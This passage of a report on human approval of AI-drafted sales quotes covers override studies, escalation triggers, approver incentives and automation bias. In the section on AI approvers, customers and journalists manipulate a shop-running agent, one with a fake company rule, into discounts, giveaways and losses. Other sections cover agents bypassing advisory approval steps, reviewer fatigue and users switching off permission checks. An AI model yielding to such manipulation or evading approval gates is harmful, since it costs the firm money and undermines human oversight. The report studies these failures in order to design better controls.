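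Evidence from stock decisions is less favourable to human overrides, though it bears only indirectly on pricing. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced profitability when they overrode a data-driven tool, although the effect varied over a product's life cycle. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, report that giving people full rights to override restocking decisions for vending machines can worsen performance.

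People also override good advice out of habit. The fashion chain Zara built a tool for recommending clearance prices that raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot. When Zara rolled the tool out in 2010, its managers often ignored it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) traced this to the managers' earlier habit of watching how fast stock sold rather than how much revenue it brought in. The longer a product's stock was likely to last, the more often managers deviated from the recommended price.

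Workload had mixed effects. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of departing from the tool's advice. Managers of franchised stores had a weak tendency to follow the tool more when they were busy. An overloaded approver might therefore override too much or too little, and you can't tell which from her override rate alone.

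Zara then added the expected revenue to the screen, which made no significant difference by itself. After it also added a reference point that showed managers whether that revenue was good, the rate at which franchise managers followed the advice rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Following the advice more often is only an improvement if the advice is good, as it seems to have been here.

Elmaghraby and colleagues (2015), in *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions*, found that salespeople at a grocery distributor were also selective. They first decided whether to change a price and then by how much, and did not blindly adopt the tool's recommendation. Approvers may not be as independent, because they usually open a finished quote that already includes the agent's price, whereas the metals salespeople had set their own price before they saw the copy's.

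### How overrides change what the algorithm learns

Many pricing tools update themselves from recent sales, so an override can affect later quotes. Suppose a tool proposes $528 a seat, the manager lowers it to $480 and the customer buys. The tool now has a record of a sale at $480 but no data on whether this customer would have paid $528. If managers cut prices mainly for customers who are about to leave, the records will show many low prices with few sales. A tool that doesn't account for why those prices were cut could wrongly estimate that discounts don't increase sales.

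*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, summarises a paper on this problem by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang. Cohen works at CRA. In their analysis, people and an algorithm together can earn more than either alone, but only if the human judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to add useful information and is not so biased that it cancels the algorithm's advantage. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors.

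This is a reason for a firm with a new pricing tool to have people price more quotes at first than the profit on those quotes alone would justify. The summary describes a framework and gives no results from a real company, so it's unclear how long this early period lasts.

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) raises a related problem with algorithms that try out different prices for holiday lets and shift towards those that earn more, while a property manager approves or overrides each price. If the manager changes the price and a guest books, it is unclear whether to credit the algorithm or the manager. A firm can't work this out later if it keeps only the final price, so it needs to save the algorithm's price too.

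### Language models are a different case

Zalando, Zara and the metals seller all used statistical pricing tools, and none tested an agent built on a language model. The copies' advantage at the metals seller came largely from consistency. A regression gives the same price for the same inputs, but an agent may propose a different discount when a salesperson words the request differently. The simulated gain of 4.9% from full automation therefore does not show what such an agent would earn.

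The closest recent test is an experiment with online sellers, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), in which participants chose pricing strategies on a dashboard like those used on online platforms. The dashboard's design led them to set prices above the competitive level, and advice from a language model did not raise prices further. When language models designed pricing algorithms on their own, the more advanced models chose high starting prices and a tit-for-tat strategy, which responds in kind to a competitor's moves. Their prices were about as high as those of the human group with the highest prices.

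Profit is an incomplete measure of good pricing, because high prices can harm customers and attract competition authorities. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether human control helps keep prices down. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control of its decisions. It found that human choice and control could greatly reduce the algorithm's tendency to raise market prices, and sometimes reverse it. The study of online sellers found that a software provider could raise prices through people's decisions, because they choose from the options it gives them. Neither experiment involved negotiated quotes or an approver.

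### A procedure for sorting quotes

The field studies measure whether people set better prices, not whether they catch mistakes. The quote for 200 seats is routine, with one product and an ordinary quantity. The model at the metals seller would probably not have sent a quote like it to a person. That would be right if software applies the volume tiers, because looking up a tier takes no judgement.

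A firm can sort its quotes in this order:

1. Let fixed rules set every price that they can determine. If the agent's quote differs from the rule, the software corrects it or sends it back, and nobody needs to approve the difference.
2. Ask the salesperson whether she knows something relevant that the system has no record of, such as a rival's written offer or an urgent deadline. If she does, a person prices the quote, however simple it is. She must name the fact, because "important customer" is already in the database.
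3. Send complex quotes to an experienced person. Signs of complexity include many lines, custom work, and a size or cost far outside the usual range. She should write down her own price before she sees the agent's.
4. Let a pricing tool handle the routine quotes that remain, meaning those that resemble many the firm has priced before. If the firm has only a language-model agent, it should first test the agent's prices on past quotes and keep people on these quotes until the results are good enough.
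5. Compare each human change with a forecast, as the Zalando researchers did. If the forecast shows that the change will lose money and the person has named no missing fact, a colleague should look at it before the quote goes out.

Limits on discount or deal size apply on top of this sorting. At the invented firm, this might work as follows.

| Quote | Who sets the price | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seats, with a 22% volume discount in the agent's draft | The price rules, at 12% | The volume tier determines the discount |
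| 200 seats for a customer with a cheaper written offer from a rival | A person | The system has no record of the offer |
| 900 seats across four countries, with installation and custom terms | An experienced person | Few past quotes resemble it |
| A 60-seat renewal with a discretionary loyalty discount | A tested pricing tool | The firm has priced many like it |

If the invented firm's quotes split in the same proportions as those in the metals simulation, 160 of its 500 weekly quotes would go to people and 340 to the rules and the tool. At 8 minutes each, the 160 would take about 21 of the approvers' 30 hours. They could take more time, because difficult quotes take longer. At a little over 11 minutes each, they would use up all 30 hours.

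Approvers can best use any time left over to check randomly chosen routine quotes. At 8 minutes each, they could check about 65 a week. If they price these quotes without seeing the tool's price, and the firm randomly chooses which of the two prices to offer the customer, it can compare the profits after a few months to learn whether it has correctly separated the quotes that need a person from those that don't.

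## Setting escalation limits and choosing the approver

Once a firm knows which prices people should set, it has to decide which finished quotes an approver must read before they go out. It can do this in six steps: choose the limits that software enforces, list the triggers for review, estimate how many reviews its approvers can do, set the triggers to match that number, name the approvers, and decide what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

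### Limits the software enforces

A hard limit is one that neither the agent nor a manager in a hurry can bypass. At the invented firm, the volume tiers and the $450 floor would both be hard limits. The software would not produce a quote below the floor until the finance director had recorded an exception.

A limit written only in the agent's instructions is not a hard limit, and neither is an approval step that the agent can bypass. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research on agents that write software, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection but leave the action possible, from effective gates, which tie the decision to a point where the system can block the action. A firm can check which kind it has by refusing a test quote and then trying to send it by every route open to the agent and the salesperson.

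Price floors matter because of how companies pay salespeople. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment, whose salespeople mostly earn a fixed salary plus a share of the revenue they bring in. The paper's model shows what can go wrong when such a salesperson doesn't know how much a customer would pay.

Suppose a seat costs the invented firm $300, and the most a customer would pay for one is equally likely to be any amount from $200 to $600. A higher price earns more per sale but makes a sale less likely. Average revenue is highest at a price of $300, half the top amount. Average profit is highest at $450, halfway between the firm's cost and the top amount. A salesperson who earns a share of revenue would therefore earn the most by selling at cost, $300.

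The conflict shrinks when the salesperson knows the most the customer would pay, because charging that price maximizes both revenue and profit, provided it covers the cost. In line with this, the firms surveyed gave larger personal discount limits to salespeople with more experience and ability. They gave smaller limits where demand fluctuated or technology changed quickly, probably because head office knows more than the salesperson about these trends.

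### Triggers for review

Triggers decide which of the quotes inside the hard limits go to a person. The invented firm might start with these.

| Trigger | Setting | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | More than 15% in total | A discount with a weak or false reason |
| Margin | Less than 40% of the price | A modest discount on a product that costs a lot to supply |
| Unusual terms | Anything outside the standard contract | A promise that costs more than a discount would |
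| New customer | A first order above $20,000 | Wrong company details or a customer who can't pay |
| Missing data | No quantity, cost or current contract on record | A gap that the agent filled with a guess |
| Total concessions to one customer | More than $10,000 in 12 months | Small favours that add up |

A discount limit alone misses many other concessions. A quote at 10% off with free installation and a right to cancel after three months would pass it easily. The last trigger should therefore count credits, refunds, free months and free services, as well as any discount beyond the volume tier. The software should also treat a blank field as a trigger, not as a zero.

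DealHub's *The New AI Buying Agenda* proposes deciding which steps an agent may complete alone by scoring each one on impact, repeatability, risk and "governance readiness". Governance readiness means whether the firm has put its policy into the software, and it counts for more than the other three criteria combined. Under this scheme, an agent may apply a discount within an approved band, but it may only make recommendations on exceptions and has no role in first-of-their-kind deals. DealHub sells software for this and offers no test of the scheme, but it is right that an agent shouldn't be given a rule that exists only in an approver's head.

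Triggers can also be so broad that they don't separate routine deals from unusual ones. Gangadhar's *Effectiveness of Price Delegation* quotes a business case in which more than 80% of deals were "exceptions" that marketing and sales had to negotiate between themselves.

### When a review pays for itself

Without a review, the average loss on a quote is the chance that it contains a material error multiplied by what the error would cost. A review removes the share of that loss given by the catch rate, and it takes up an approver's time. Reviewing a quote therefore pays when

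chance of an error × loss × catch rate > cost of the review.

Suppose an hour of an approver's time costs the invented firm $90, so an 8-minute review costs $12. A ten-point mistake in the volume discount on a 200-seat quote loses $12,000. If approvers catch 60% of errors, the review pays as long as at least one such quote in 600 is wrong. About one quote in 50 at this firm contains a material error, so the firm should clearly review quotes of this size. The same mistake on a 10-seat quote loses only $600, so a review pays only if more than one quote in 30 is wrong. At the firm's average error rate, reviewing these smaller quotes isn't worth the time unless something else about the quote looks suspicious.

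The cost of a review includes the approver's time and the cost of sending back sound quotes. If she sends back 4% of sound quotes and each one costs $50 in extra work and annoyance, the average review costs about $14 rather than $12. The loss from an error should include only what the firm can't recover. A wrong address on an invoice is easy to correct, but a wrong price in a signed contract may not be.

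The firm can estimate the chance of an error from past credit notes, billing disputes and random checks, but it needs a separate test to measure the catch rate. The estimates will be rough but still good enough to separate the 200-seat quote from the 10-seat one.

### Fitting the triggers to the hours

More quotes may pass this test than the 225 a week that the approvers can read carefully. If they try to read all 500, and rushing cuts their catch rate from 60% to 20%, they stop two of the ten errors in an average week. If they read only the riskiest 225, and those contain eight of the errors, they stop 60% of the eight, or an average of 4.8 a week.

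Both catch rates are assumptions, and so are the eight errors. The answer changes with them.

| Assumptions | Errors stopped in a hurried review of all 500 | Errors stopped in a careful review of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Hurried reviews catch 40% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Hurried reviews catch 50% | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Careful reviews catch only 40% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| The 225 contain 4.5 errors, as a random choice would on average | 2.0 | 2.7 |
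| The 225 contain 4.5 errors and hurried reviews catch 40% | 4.0 | 2.7 |

With the eight errors and the 60% catch rate, reading fewer quotes is better as long as hurried reviews catch less than 48% of the errors. If the triggers pick quotes no better than chance, that threshold drops to 27%. A firm that doesn't know which of its quotes are risky has a much weaker case for leaving some unread.

The same arithmetic shows whether to hire more approvers. The other 275 quotes contain two errors. Reviewing them carefully would take almost 37 more hours, cost $3,300 and stop 1.2 errors a week, so the extra review is worth paying for if an average error costs more than $2,750.

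The firm can test the triggers on the last three months of quotes and count how many they would have sent to a person each week. It then adjusts the settings until the busiest week fits within the available review hours. Random checks of routine quotes also take time, so the triggers should send fewer than 225 quotes a week. If the firm wants 65 random checks a week, the triggers can send up to 160 quotes.

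A company may later want to relax its escalation limits. In Jarmak's review, an agent's authority would widen step by step within one class of action, and success in one class would not count as evidence for another. So a good year with renewals would justify a higher limit for renewals but not for new customers.

### Approval as a limited supply of attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a similar argument about agents that write and run software. Many of these systems pause risky actions until a person approves them. Turan argues that people who judge these systems wrongly assume that every action has one correct risk label and that the reviewer is always available and reliable.

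Turan examined the first assumption by collecting 125 agent actions, mostly difficult cases, and having a language model play three reviewers who each classified every action as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Because a model played all three reviewers, the result doesn't show how much people would agree. A firm can find out how much its own managers agree by having two of them separately classify the same 50 old quotes.

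The second part of the paper is a simulation in which the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
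|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human participants, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It shows that sending more to a person can make a system less safe if attention declines in this way. It doesn't show how fast deal desk reviewers tire, so it doesn't justify a firm copying the 64%.

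Turan also limits the argument to judgments that have no checkable answer. The argument would apply to whether a loyal customer deserves another five points off, but not to whether an order qualifies for a volume tier.

### How people get around limits

Some salespeople will adjust their deals to fit a limit once they know it. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) found that the sales of small retail teams clustered at the levels where a bonus or a higher commission rate began. The study covered pay thresholds rather than approval limits, but it suggests that sales staff watch thresholds closely.

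At the invented firm, many quotes at 15% and almost none at 16% would suggest that salespeople are avoiding review. People also like round numbers, so the firm should check whether the cluster moves when the limit changes. An agent makes avoiding review easier, because a salesperson can ask it for the largest discount that needs no approval on every quote. Random checks of quotes that need no approval help, as does reviewing each salesperson's discounts over time. Managers told Lo and colleagues that they raise the matter with salespeople who repeatedly give high discounts.

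Splitting an order gets around a limit on deal size. Suppose the firm sends every quote above $100,000 to the deal desk. The 200 seats cost $105,600 at the correct 12% discount, so that quote goes to the deal desk. If smaller orders also get 12%, two quotes for 100 seats cost $52,800 each, and neither goes there. The software should add up all quotes to the same customer, including its subsidiaries, over a period such as 90 days. It should also recalculate the price when an order shrinks. Otherwise, a customer could order 250 seats to get 22% off, then cancel 50 and keep the discount.

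Pressure at the end of a quarter is harder to deal with because the approver may feel it too. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading seller of business software whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more commission, and this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) adds that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople, with an average discount of more than 30%.

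A simplified version of such a plan shows why they did it. Suppose the invented firm pays 5% commission up to a quarterly quota and 10% after that. A salesperson who has already met her quota would earn $10,560 on the 200 seats if the customer signs at the correct price this quarter, but $5,280 if the customer signs at that price next quarter. If a 22% discount persuades the customer to sign now, she earns $9,360. That is $4,080 more than she would earn by waiting, while the firm receives $12,000 less than it would at the correct price.

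Schireson (2011), in *There must be a better way to sell software*, observes from experience that buyers don't believe the price will go up after the quarter ends and have learned to game the system. A firm that relaxes its escalation limits in the last week of the quarter rewards these buyers for waiting. It would do better to keep the limits and give approvers more hours to review any extra quotes.

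### Choosing the approver

Approvers whose pay depends on the same deals have a reason to let them through. A reader of Kwak's article who claimed 25 years in the business replied that salespeople could seldom give more than 30% off without permission. He blamed the discounts on executives chasing quarterly numbers, and possibly on how the managers who authorised them were paid. This is one person's recollection, but it fits research on sales managers' other decisions. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay data from 244 firms to study managers who were close to meeting their own quotas and so had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower their targets. Benson estimated that this interest explained 13% to 15% of such decisions.

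Whoever approves exceptions should not earn a commission or bonus on the deal. A firm with a deal desk can put it under finance and pay its staff a fixed salary. A smaller firm can ask a sales manager from another team to approve exceptions, provided the deal doesn't count toward that manager's quota. Paying approvers according to margin may not work well. The managers Lo and colleagues interviewed avoided margin-based pay for salespeople because margins are easy to manipulate and it is hard to convince staff that nobody has done so.

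An approver from finance may instead lean toward refusal, because a lost sale has no consequences for her while a bad quote she approved may embarrass her. The firm should therefore track the good quotes she refuses as well as the errors she misses.

The reason a quote is escalated should determine who reviews it. Quotes with unusual terms go to a lawyer and those with low margins go to finance. A quote with missing data goes back to the salesperson, because a manager can't approve it without that information. Each quote also needs one named person who is responsible for all of it. If a director and a lawyer both sign, each may assume that the other checked the quantity.

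A firm can also avoid some approvals by making salespeople pay for the discounts they give. Gangadhar compared two vehicle dealerships in India over five years and 15,746 sales. At one, a manager had to approve every discount. From the third year, the other let salespeople grant discounts without approval, up to the commission they had earned that month on extras such as accessories and insurance. The discount came out of that commission, so the dealership no longer bore its cost. Sales, gross profit and the salespeople's earnings all rose. But the dealership introduced the commission on extras at the same time, so the study doesn't show which change caused the increases. The results also may not apply to software contracts, because negotiating one differs from selling vehicles to individuals.

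### When nobody answers

Approvers fall ill, travel and sit in meetings, so a process that depends on one person will sometimes stop. The worst response is to let the software release unapproved quotes after a set time. Approvers are likely to put off the difficult quotes, which would then go out unread. A salesperson could also get a doubtful quote released by submitting it on a day his manager is away.

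Holding a quote for review also costs money. The firm's margin on the 200 seats at the correct price is $45,600, so if a day's wait raises the chance of losing the deal by one percentage point, it costs $456 on average. If each error would cost $12,000, reviewing one of the riskiest 225 quotes saves about $256 on average, so a slow review can cost more than it saves.

The invented firm might handle this as follows:

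1. The quote waits four working hours for the named approver, whose calendar the software checks first so that it can skip anyone who is away.
2. It then goes to a named deputy with the same authority and the same freedom from commission.
3. After one working day it goes to the head of the deal desk, who must decide or hand it to someone who will.
4. Meanwhile, the salesperson may send a quote that needs no approval, such as the 200 seats at 12%, and tell the customer that the firm is still considering the rest of the request.
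5. The software never treats silence as consent, and it records every missed deadline.

If many quotes miss the deadline, the firm has overestimated its review hours and should add approvers or narrow the triggers.

### An AI as first approver

A second AI agent could read every quote immediately and would always be available, so a firm may want it to approve quotes first and pass only doubtful cases to a person. The best-documented trial of something similar took place in a shop rather than a sales department. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them employees, through the office chat.

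Customers talked the agent into offering many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave some items away. An employee questioned why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff. The agent then announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and put another agent, called the CEO, in charge of the shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Both cost the shop more than discounts because the shop gave up the whole payment, so a firm that tracked only discounts would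 have missed the losses and judged the new approver a success.

Anthropic concluded that the supervising agent wasn't much help and may have made matters worse. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. One of the most effective changes was requiring the shopkeeper agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also improved the tools and instructions, and customers grew tired of asking for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

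Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both setups. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of a reporter's account, a person at first had to approve the agent's orders, but the agent could later make purchases of up to $80 on its own. Nearly 70 journalists tried to persuade it, one by citing a fake company rule. The agent gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to break it, but business customers also push for discounts, and some will invent reasons. The loss doesn't show how the supervising agent alone performed.

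Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of choosing the goods and setting the prices at a shop in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founder speaks of zero human "decision-makers" in such businesses. But Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News mention a person who approves certain things and a board that signs off on major decisions. An employee told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that the most consistent customer behavior is bargaining with the agent and asking for discounts. None of these reports gives figures for how often the agent agrees.

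The evidence comes from small shops, and newer models may be harder to persuade. For now, a firm should let a second AI add quotes to the approver's queue but not remove any. The firm should also give the second AI the customer's original request and the price rules, so that it judges the quote against those rather than the first agent's explanation.

Suppose the second AI reads the 275 quotes that nobody at the invented firm reviews, and flags one of the two bad ones and 5% of the sound ones. This adds about 15 reviews, or two hours of work, a week. If approvers catch 60% of the errors they see, the extra work pays for itself when an average error costs more than $300. Now suppose the firm instead lets the second AI clear quotes from the riskiest 225, which include eight bad ones, and it clears three of those because it misses the same mistakes as the first agent. The approvers then see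 only five bad quotes and stop three, whereas they would stop an average of 4.8 if they read all 225 themselves.

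## Why approvers accept wrong proposals

An approver can read the $93,600 quote from top to bottom and still approve it. The best evidence on why this happens comes from people who checked AI proposals when hiring, marking schoolwork, extracting figures from company reports and reviewing software. None of them worked on a deal desk, so how far each result applies to sales depends on how closely the task resembles checking a quote.

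### Anchoring on the proposal

People who see a suggested number first often stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A manager who opens a quote for 200 seats at 22% off may only check whether 22% looks wrong, without working out what the seats should cost. Many incorrect discounts would pass that check.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a wrong suggested grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with each of its five answers marked right or wrong. Four right answers earned 8 out of 10 and one right answer earned 2, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The suggested grade was 5, which was always wrong. The researchers randomly attributed it to a colleague or to an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

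When the fair grade was 8, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points away from it if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label made the distance 22% larger. When the fair grade was 2, the average distances were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

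So a suggestion that was three points off left an average error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, even though the list showed the correct answer. No group graded without a suggestion, so some of this error may come not from anchoring but from teachers who would have marked generously or strictly anyway. Still, errors were large under both labels, which suggests a manager might accept a wrong discount from a colleague almost as readily as one from an agent.

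The AI label mattered only when the suggested grade was too harsh. The nearest equivalent in sales may be an agent that withholds a discount the customer has earned. If it quoted 300 seats at 12% off instead of 22%, it would overcharge the customer by $18,000. Managers might miss that error more often because an agent made it, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same with the overgenerous quote for 200 seats. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, whereas approvers face a queue.

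Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a choice with less to check. In their experiment, 528 people worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. Each scenario had four candidates with about equally good résumés, two of them white men and the other two both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic men. A fifth, unqualified candidate helped disguise the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

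Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured neither group. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press account, links the roughly 90% figure to the most severe bias, in which the AI recommended candidates from only one group. In that case, people's choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's.

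This doesn't mean that approvers would accept 90% of wrong prices, because the candidates were about equally qualified and no single choice was clearly a mistake. The bias appeared only across many choices. A manager can look up a volume tier but has no such check on a discretionary discount. Suppose the agent offers large customers an 8% loyalty discount and equally loyal small customers 3%. Each quote looks reasonable by itself, so an approver who sees them one at a time may never notice the pattern. Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

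### Workload and the effort of correcting

Checking figures against a table is closer to reviewing a quote. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers each mark ten greenhouse gas emissions figures as correct or incorrect. For each figure, the screen showed a table from a company report, the figure an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the rules for choosing the right one. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

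The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Participants who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure.

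Approving a wrong quote can cost a sales department far more than refusing a correct one. At the invented firm, approving a quote with the wrong volume discount on 200 seats costs as much as 240 false refusals at $50 each. If refusing a quote takes more work than approving it, because the approver must rebuild it or write a justification, approvers may make fewer mistakes overall and still cost the firm more. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another correct those it rejects. A deal desk could do this by letting approvers send quotes back for someone else to correct.

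How often participants caught an error also depended on what they needed to know to recognise it.

| Error in the proposed figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for choosing figures | 31% |

The 22% discount resembles the last type because it is a real discount that the rules don't allow for this order. Online workers knew little about emissions reporting, so a manager who knows the price tiers should do better than 31%, but one who has to look them up may not.

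A heavy workload makes such errors harder to find. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews, which found that workload and time pressure increase reliance on automation. People are also more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify. A manager who has 3.6 minutes for a quote that needs 8 will probably check whatever is quickest, such as whether the total adds up, and accept the reason for the discount without checking it.

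Giving approvers more time may help only a little. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent barely correlated with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show how they would have done under a deadline.

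### Attitudes to AI

Of those online workers, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Their answers predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who liked AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Choosing sceptics as approvers may not help, because the researchers measured attitudes rather than changing them, and the sceptics may have differed in other ways. The Greek teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than a human colleague, yet they corrected its harsh grades less. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou's comment that "distrust didn’t make them more vigilant". The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident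 with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

In the hiring experiment, participants who thought the AI's advice was poor or unimportant could still follow its bias in some conditions. A manager can likewise distrust an agent and still approve its quote without opening the price table. An explicit warning may protect against an AI's bias better than a general dislike of AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in medicine in which warning people about AI errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

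### Weak accountability

People may also check less carefully when they feel that someone else is responsible for the answer, though the evidence for this is thinner. After grading, the Greek teachers rated how responsible and how able the original grader was. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived responsibility accounts for about 47% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived ability for about 73%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

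Those estimates deserve caution. Teachers answered the questions after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also attributes much of the deference to a belief that the AI was more able, but it isn't clear how that fits with its finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, even when the grade was harsh.

In the emissions task, a £0.75 bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. Beck and colleagues think the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants may already have been doing their best at a hard task. Similarly, a bonus for catching errors wouldn't help a sales manager see volume tiers that her screen doesn't show.

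Neither experiment required participants to explain a bad approval to anyone afterwards, so neither shows what would happen if a sales director regularly reviewed missed errors with approvers. At many firms, approvers may never hear about those errors and so have no reason to change how they read quotes.

### Rare errors and repeated approvals

If one quote in 50 is wrong, an approver at the invented firm who spends 8 minutes on each quote would read for almost seven hours, on average, for every error. If she approved every quote unread, she would be right 98% of the time. Romeo and Conti point out that people often stop evaluating a system's output critically when they consider the system highly reliable, so an agent's mistakes can be harder to catch when it makes few of them.

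A short run of good proposals doesn't seem to be enough to make approvers accept wrong ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw three correct figures at the start did about as well afterwards as those who saw three wrong ones. But four of the next seven figures were wrong, so participants had much less time to get used to approving than someone who has seen 49 sound quotes in a row.

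Coding agents give people a lot of that practice. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users are choosier about the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. That may be because plans arrive less often and affect more of the work, or because they contain more to disagree with. Like a plan, a quote is a complete proposal, so a deal desk shouldn't assume that its approvers will agree to 97% of quotes just because programmers agree to 97% of commands.

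Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager approving her firm's prices. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

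These testers have little in common with an approver who sees 15 varied quotes a day, but more with one who approves 100 nearly identical renewals in an afternoon. She may also try to stop the requests altogether. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A sales manager who wants fewer requests might ask for a higher discount limit, or tell her team to keep renewal discounts just below the current limit.

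### Seven months of code review

A single session can't show what happens to approvers who do the job for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share software and review changes to it, to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. They completed 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. A review could approve the change, ask for corrections or only leave comments.

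| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often and the rest didn't change.

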